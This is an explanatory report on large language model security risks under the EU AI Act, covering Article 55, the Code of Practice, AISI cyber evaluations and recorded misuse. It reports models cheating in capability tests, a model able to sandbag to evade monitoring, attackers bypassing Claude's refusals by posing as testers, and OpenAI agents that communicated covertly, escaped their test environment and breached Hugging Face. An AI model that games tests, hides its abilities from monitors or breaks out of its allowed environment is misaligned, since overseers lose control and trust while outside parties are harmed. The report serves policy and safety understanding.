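# Security Risks of Large Language Models under the EU AI Act and Later Regulation

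## Language models, security risk and the structure of the AI Act

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The models can write working software and explain chemistry, and the same skills can help someone break into a computer network. The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 55 places security duties on providers of the most capable models.

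### Models, agents and the companies behind them

A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The finished weights are the model, so anyone who has a copy can run it. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

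Older machine-learning models needed new labelled data for each task. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, give the example of a brain-tumour detector that worked well on scans from one medical centre but much worse on similar scans from another. A large language model can be used for many tasks and develops abilities that nobody designed into it. Its developer therefore cannot list in advance everything the model can do or everything people will do with it.

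An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next command. This lets an agent scan a server for weaknesses itself, rather than just tell a person how to do it as a chatbot can.

The Act distinguishes companies by their part in this chain. The provider of a model develops it, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream developer (in the Act, a "downstream provider") builds a product on a model, often someone else's. The deployer uses the product in its own work. If a bank answers customers through a start-up's chatbot that runs on a model from the French company Mistral AI, then Mistral is the model's provider, the start-up is the downstream developer and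 the bank is the deployer. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives an example of a deployer's duty, in which a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and target advertising at them has to put up a notice itself. The Act also distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the whole product, including its interface and filters. Most of the Act's rules apply to systems, but Article 55 applies to models.

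### Three kinds of security risk

Misuse occurs when a person who wants to do harm gets a model to help. Gstrein and colleagues call general-purpose AI a dual-use technology for this reason, and mention phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for while carrying out some other task. The closest risk in the 2024 list by Gstrein and colleagues is accidents that happen when people rely on inaccurate output. Then in July 2026, 高 reports, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

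The remaining kind of risk is an attack on the model itself. Thieves may copy the weights, or an insider may tamper with the training. An outsider can also attack through the text the model reads. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that opens it may follow them as if they came from its user.

These risks overlap. A criminal who uses prompts to bypass a model's refusals is attacking the model in order to misuse it, and a thief who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. Distinguishing the risks is still useful because the defences differ. Monitoring customers' accounts may catch a fraudster, but it does not protect against a model that goes wrong in its developer's own laboratory.

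### A law built on intended use

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. EU rules for machinery or medical devices start from the product's purpose and require the manufacturer to show that it is safe before selling it. The Commission applied the same procedure to AI. The provider states a system's intended purpose, which places it in one of four risk levels, and the level determines the duties.

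The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, an overview by the body in which member states' governments negotiate laws, gives examples for each level:

- Unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, are illegal.
- High-risk uses, such as recruitment and the granting of loans, require rigorous testing and human supervision.
- Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
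- Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and video games, carry no duties.

Lawmakers kept this approach in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. The regulation narrows the term "safety component" and ties a system's safety function to the purpose its provider has set for it.

A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products, so it has no single intended purpose. The same model can rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and write a birthday poem, which the Act does not regulate. The mismatch is worse for security, because no serious provider sells a model for writing ransomware. A law that starts from the declared purpose therefore misses that use, and the people who do intend it will not follow the Act's conformity procedures.

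The 2021 proposal contained no provisions on such models, as Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* recounts. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, followed the use-based logic to its conclusion. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes its compromise text, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". They would have stayed outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application.

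### How the negotiators added a chapter on models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council adopted its negotiating position, which still based regulation on how a system would be used. Its new Article 4b would have covered general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The law firm CMS attributes the subsequent change in approach to the success of generative AI, which made intended use seem an insufficient basis for regulation. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text whose Article 28b set requirements for "foundation models", large models that other products build on. These requirements applied before the models were integrated into any system.

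The two institutions then had to merge their texts, and the talks stalled in November. Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, had proposed graduated duties on foundation models, but France, Germany and Italy opposed the plan, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. France wanted "regulated self-regulation" instead, as Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reports, and Germany and Italy backed it in an informal paper.

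To settle the dispute, Spain offered a compromise text on 28 November, preserved in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It proposed "very limited obligations" for all general-purpose models, additional obligations for the most capable ones, and codes of practice through which companies could show compliance. The codes look like a concession to the French position, though the underlying obligations were binding. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May.

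The Spanish draft contained three of the four duties now in Article 55, almost word for word. Two changes matter for security. The draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while the final text limits that duty to providers of the most capable class of models and adds adversarial testing. The final text also covers risks from a model's "development", while the draft covered only risks from the point when the model was placed on the market, meaning first made available in the EU.

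The Act calls the most capable class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. It presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale. Maham and Küspert's 2023 report, which Gstrein and colleagues summarise, uses "systemic" differently, applying it to the concentration of power in a few companies.

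Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, adds four duties for the provider of a systemic-risk model:

- It must evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
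- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, placing on the market or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.
- It must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

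The last duty deals with attacks on the model, while the others can cover both misuse and harm the model causes without being instructed to. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of cybersecurity is "adequate".

### The Code of Practice

Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (here "the Code") concerns Article 55; two other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking, appointed by the Commission, led the drafting over nine months and took several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other experts. They write in the opening statement of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under Article 55's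 duties.

Signatories have to look for any systemic risk their model may pose. Whatever they find, they must always examine four risks that the drafters specified in an appendix:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes it easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
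- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Loss of control is the most serious form of harm that a model causes without being instructed to. The other three risks on the list mainly involve misuse. Theft of the weights is not on the list, and the Code covers it in separate security commitments.

The Code is voluntary and has less legal force than its prominence suggests. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, such a standard gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities start by assuming they comply. EU lawmakers state in recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation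 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that would have raised its status. The Commission now has to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. It and the AI Board, which consists of member states' representatives, had already judged this one adequate.

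The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises companies that sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. The list has since become shorter. In September 2026 the European Commission named 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Accexible, the first name on the Commission's list in April, was no longer on it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign,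 is still not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

The number of signatures is a poor guide to how much of the risk the Code covers. Many signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no systemic-risk model, and for them the security commitments change nothing. It matters far more that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in and that Meta and the Chinese developers are out. (The "more than 180 organizations" in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

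### Timetable

The Act's rules take effect in stages, and the 2026 amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight unacceptable practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
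| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The duties on general-purpose models applied for one year before they could be enforced. Article 113, as consolidated in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, set the chapter on these models to begin to apply in August 2025 but delayed Article 101, on fines. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the gap as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards.

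Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The omnibus did not change Article 55 or its dates. The chapter on models, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, is now in force, while the high-risk rules at the centre of that proposal will not start until the end of 2027.

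The Commission has begun to use its new position. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

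## What current models can do for an attacker

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and the value of an evaluation depends on the test used. A model may know a lot about network security but be unable to break into a network. Even a model that can break in unaided may add little for attackers who could already do so. Testers therefore distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with other available tools. Nearly all the cyber results below concern capability.

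### How testers measure dangerous capability

The cheapest method is to give a model exam questions on, say, virology or network security and compare its score with that of human experts. A low score is fairly good evidence that the model knows little of use to an attacker. A high score shows only knowledge, and it may not show even that if the model saw the questions and answers in training, a problem testers call contamination.

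In a capture-the-flag task, the model receives a program or server with a deliberate flaw and has to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". A computer can check the flag, which makes it easy to run many tasks and compare models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started with public puzzles of this kind. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on because the puzzles were too simple and too unlike real networks, and hardly represented a defender's monitoring. Models also cheat at them. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI checked tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. So a captured flag does not prove that the model has the skill the puzzle was designed to test.

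AISI replaced short puzzles with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks of many machines. The model has to move from machine to machine, keep track of what it has found and recover from dead ends. This tests planning and persistence, which short puzzles do not. AISI acknowledges that in the early ranges, specialists had arranged the flaws in a sequence that led to the goal, there were no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

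Testers can also have a model search real software for flaws that nobody planted. If it finds one that the software's makers do not know about (a "zero-day"), the finding matters outside the laboratory because the flaw may exist wherever the software runs. If the model finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether there was a flaw to find. Testers also have to withhold the details of any flaw until the makers have fixed it, so outsiders must take much of the result on trust.

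Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare how they do on the same tasks. These trials are slow and expensive, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results appear. The participants are also volunteers, who may try less hard than a real attacker.

Each of these methods can also miss some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not find it doing this unprompted, but a poor score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. Making tests more realistic can also make them less safe. AISI gave agents internet access in some cyber tests because an attacker would have it, and some of the agents acted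 against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### From short puzzles to a hardened network

To track progress, AISI estimates how long each task in a fixed set would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Under AISI's test conditions, that length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

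In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

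The exact rate is uncertain because AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and had few timings for the six long ones. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was removed from the data. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures software engineering skill in a similar way, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), which lowers scores. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time.

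This growth does not depend on anyone training models to hack. AISI regards cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomous work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A provider that improves its programming assistant will probably also make it better at cyber attacks.

The results on AISI's ranges follow the same course:

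| Range | Network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, 32 steps, undefended | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small company, undefended | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from a later version than the one AISI first tested. The earlier version did not solve Cooling Tower, so a provider's update to an existing model can change a test result.

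Zero Energy, which AISI reported on 1 December 2026, is a much harder test than the other two. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Zero Energy's protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the research section.

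EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run in the table to an infrastructure fault that stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168. Both models built or repaired their own tools and tested hypotheses about how the defences worked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found attack paths the institute had not intentionally placed.

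One of those paths existed because AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the network's edge. Real companies misconfigure routers too, but nobody knows how the models would have done from the intended starting point.

### Finding flaws in real software

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts published in February, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. By July, Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers had pointed it at.

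OpenAI went further in September and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's rules, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model a known vulnerability and tests whether it can produce a working exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

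OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it cannot have memorised them. In tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

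The security company Irregular tested the same model for OpenAI and reached a more cautious conclusion. Its FrontierCyber suite sets goals on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
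| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. It did better on Hard than on Medium challenges, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide. Astra found new flaws in a widely deployed database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The browser flaw would not have been enough for a complete attack, because Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer.

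Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts, however, reported an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox. The two findings are compatible if the attack succeeded because the experts guided Astra, or if OpenAI's test had a less demanding standard for "hardened". OpenAI has not published enough detail to tell which explanation is correct. Both testers agree that Astra is far better than its predecessor.

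### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. The weakness was in the scheme's mathematics, whereas flaws in software usually come from programmers' mistakes. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

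Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model Mythos worked together to find an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Earlier research had shown that a certain symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure would permit an attack if someone could find that symmetry efficiently. One copy of Mythos dismissed the idea as infeasible, while another worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

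The result halves HAWK's effective key size. For a small version called HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended security, and small keys were one of HAWK's attractions. HAWK's team withdrew it from the competition. No one had deployed the scheme, and the attack does not work on the other candidates.

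Mythos also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and is still completely impractical. The model took about a week to find it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it.

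CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of 191 tasks that appeared eight days earlier, suggests that HAWK was not an unusually easy target. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes in the benchmark's easier tier and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the next.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Testers cannot ask anyone to make a biological or chemical weapon, so they use harmless stand-ins. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing from November 2023, found that models were improving rapidly in every domain it covered and overtaking expert baselines. These findings do not establish whether models help people without training, and two biology trials from 2026 had different results on that question.

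*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Of those who could use language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

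*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. But these tasks were done on a computer, and the most likely reason the results differ is that models can supply knowledge and analysis far more easily than hands-on skill.

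This is only somewhat reassuring. So few people in either group finished the laboratory sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models date from mid-2025. Besides novices, people who already have laboratory skills are a concern, because they may lack exactly the knowledge that a model provides. Neither trial studied them.

### Do the tests overstate real attacks?

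AISI itself gives most of the good reasons to doubt that an attacker could repeat the Zero Energy result against a real company. It had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Nobody was watching the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

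The absence of a response from defenders matters most. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on Irregular's tests of evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor, even though it improved on every other type of task. A model that gets better at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection may do well in a network without defenders but badly in a monitored one.

Until this autumn, evidence from outside the laboratory also supported the sceptics. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. But in late November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited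 was new, and their tools were noisy enough to detect easily, but AI made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper.

The recorded attacks are so far less sophisticated than the tests, but they are also aimed at easier targets. An attacker does not need to defeat a network like Zero Energy if many organisations have old, unpatched servers. At $168 a run, a criminal could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack 100 networks for less than $17,000, and only a few of those attacks need to succeed. AISI adds that its figures may be too low, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a skilled person.

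The objection about safeguards weakens with time. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. AISI estimated in July that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available in November. It performed about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither model completed the hardest range. If the gap stays at four to seven months, then in the first half of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities.

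### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws. AISI used models for two weeks to search for configuration errors in a test copy of its research platform, and fixed several real ones it found. A British government project called DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, went on to find hundreds of potential security issues in live government systems. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) gives these figures from the NCSC's annual review in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

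The HAWK case illustrates the defenders' argument. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls it encouraging because the evaluation process worked as intended, and reviewers found the flaw before anyone relied on the scheme. Wetmore writes for Entrust, which sells security products, but the point holds for any design still under review. It does not extend to cryptography and software already in use, where an attacker may find the flaw first or read about it before everyone has installed the fix.

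Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal because an exploit either works or fails, and a failure usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a wrong firewall rule or a bad patch can cause the very disruption they want to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. In its annual review, published six weeks later, the NCSC nevertheless expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, who own the network, can monitor and change it, and decide what counts as normal behaviour.

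The two positions differ less than they appear to. Chismon was writing about the present state of automated defence, and the review warns that defenders will keep their advantage only with investment and clear direction. The speed at which organisations can install a fix after a flaw is discovered matters most. AI has made discovery much faster, but someone still has to test the patch, schedule downtime and restart the system. According to the NCSC, even hackers with links to governments often get in through flaws that already have a patch.

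The outages of November 2026 showed what happens when organisations hurry. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Many people suspected hackers or AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyber attack. Microsoft blamed a latent defect in a network fix and said that AI had not caused its outage. (Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.)

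The NSA's outage was indirectly linked to AI. In October, researchers had used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly after this patching, including at the NSA. No attacker was involved, and Chismon had described this kind of harm two months earlier.

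More urgent patches are coming. On 17 November American authorities told organisations to install a fix for Java, another very common language, after the start-up Calif used AI to help find a bug in it. Two weeks later, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by advising IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Reducing exposure is the safer of the two measures, because owners have more time to test a patch if attackers cannot reach the system.

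## Recorded attacks by people and by models

Attackers were using language models against real organisations a year before any model defeated AISI's hardened test network. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used Claude. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences.

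In the campaign described in Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, attackers used Claude to find and exploit weaknesses, collect passwords and analyse stolen data, mostly with little human direction. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Piscitello quotes Anthropic's claim that this was the "first documented case" of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

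Security researchers outside Anthropic were sceptical. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) did not include the attackers' network addresses or other technical traces, so nobody else could look for the same intruders or check the figure of 80 to 90 per cent for Claude's share of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

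### Spies, criminals and a hacktivist in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Outsiders can check more of this report, because it lists technical traces for several cases and Microsoft had published its own account of one group's methods in July. These are the main cyber cases:

| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained |
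|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, linked to the group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Software for a drone's vision system; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte of data from one provider; data on about 200 customers of another |
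| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations in several industries and governments | Student data; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) | European political parties, media and think-tanks | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

Anthropic reports that in most of these operations Claude carried out attacks or coordinated other agents that did, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. It does not give a single figure for Claude's share of the work. In one ShinyHunters case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. The Russian group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. The Changsha group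 ran a research programme that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed every time.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its cases better support the claim that AI makes attacks faster. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were dangerous before they had Claude. Two members of the Changsha group were computing students, and one had already interned at a security company. The hacktivist, who attacked several organisations alone, is the best example of a person doing what used to take a team. None of these cases has a comparison group, because Anthropic can see what attackers did with Claude but not what they would have managed without it. Anthropic also chose the most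 notable cases and describes them as untypical, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyber attacks that used its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. Most criminals have been working with weaker models than those that testers examine, which helps explain why the recorded attacks are less sophisticated than the ones seen in tests.

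The same report covers fraud, influence operations, surveillance, and biological and conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese operation that used Claude to score social media posts by political sensitivity and flag people for "control". Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target.

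### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its platform. The company did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a difficult capture-the-flag test, and had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions of the models to measure their full ability. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) notes that others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

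OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs two months earlier, in May, when agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other messages on an internal server. The server supplied software packages to the isolated test machines, and previously unknown flaws in it also let agents reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. The people who dealt with the outage did not know what the messages meant. They repaired and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

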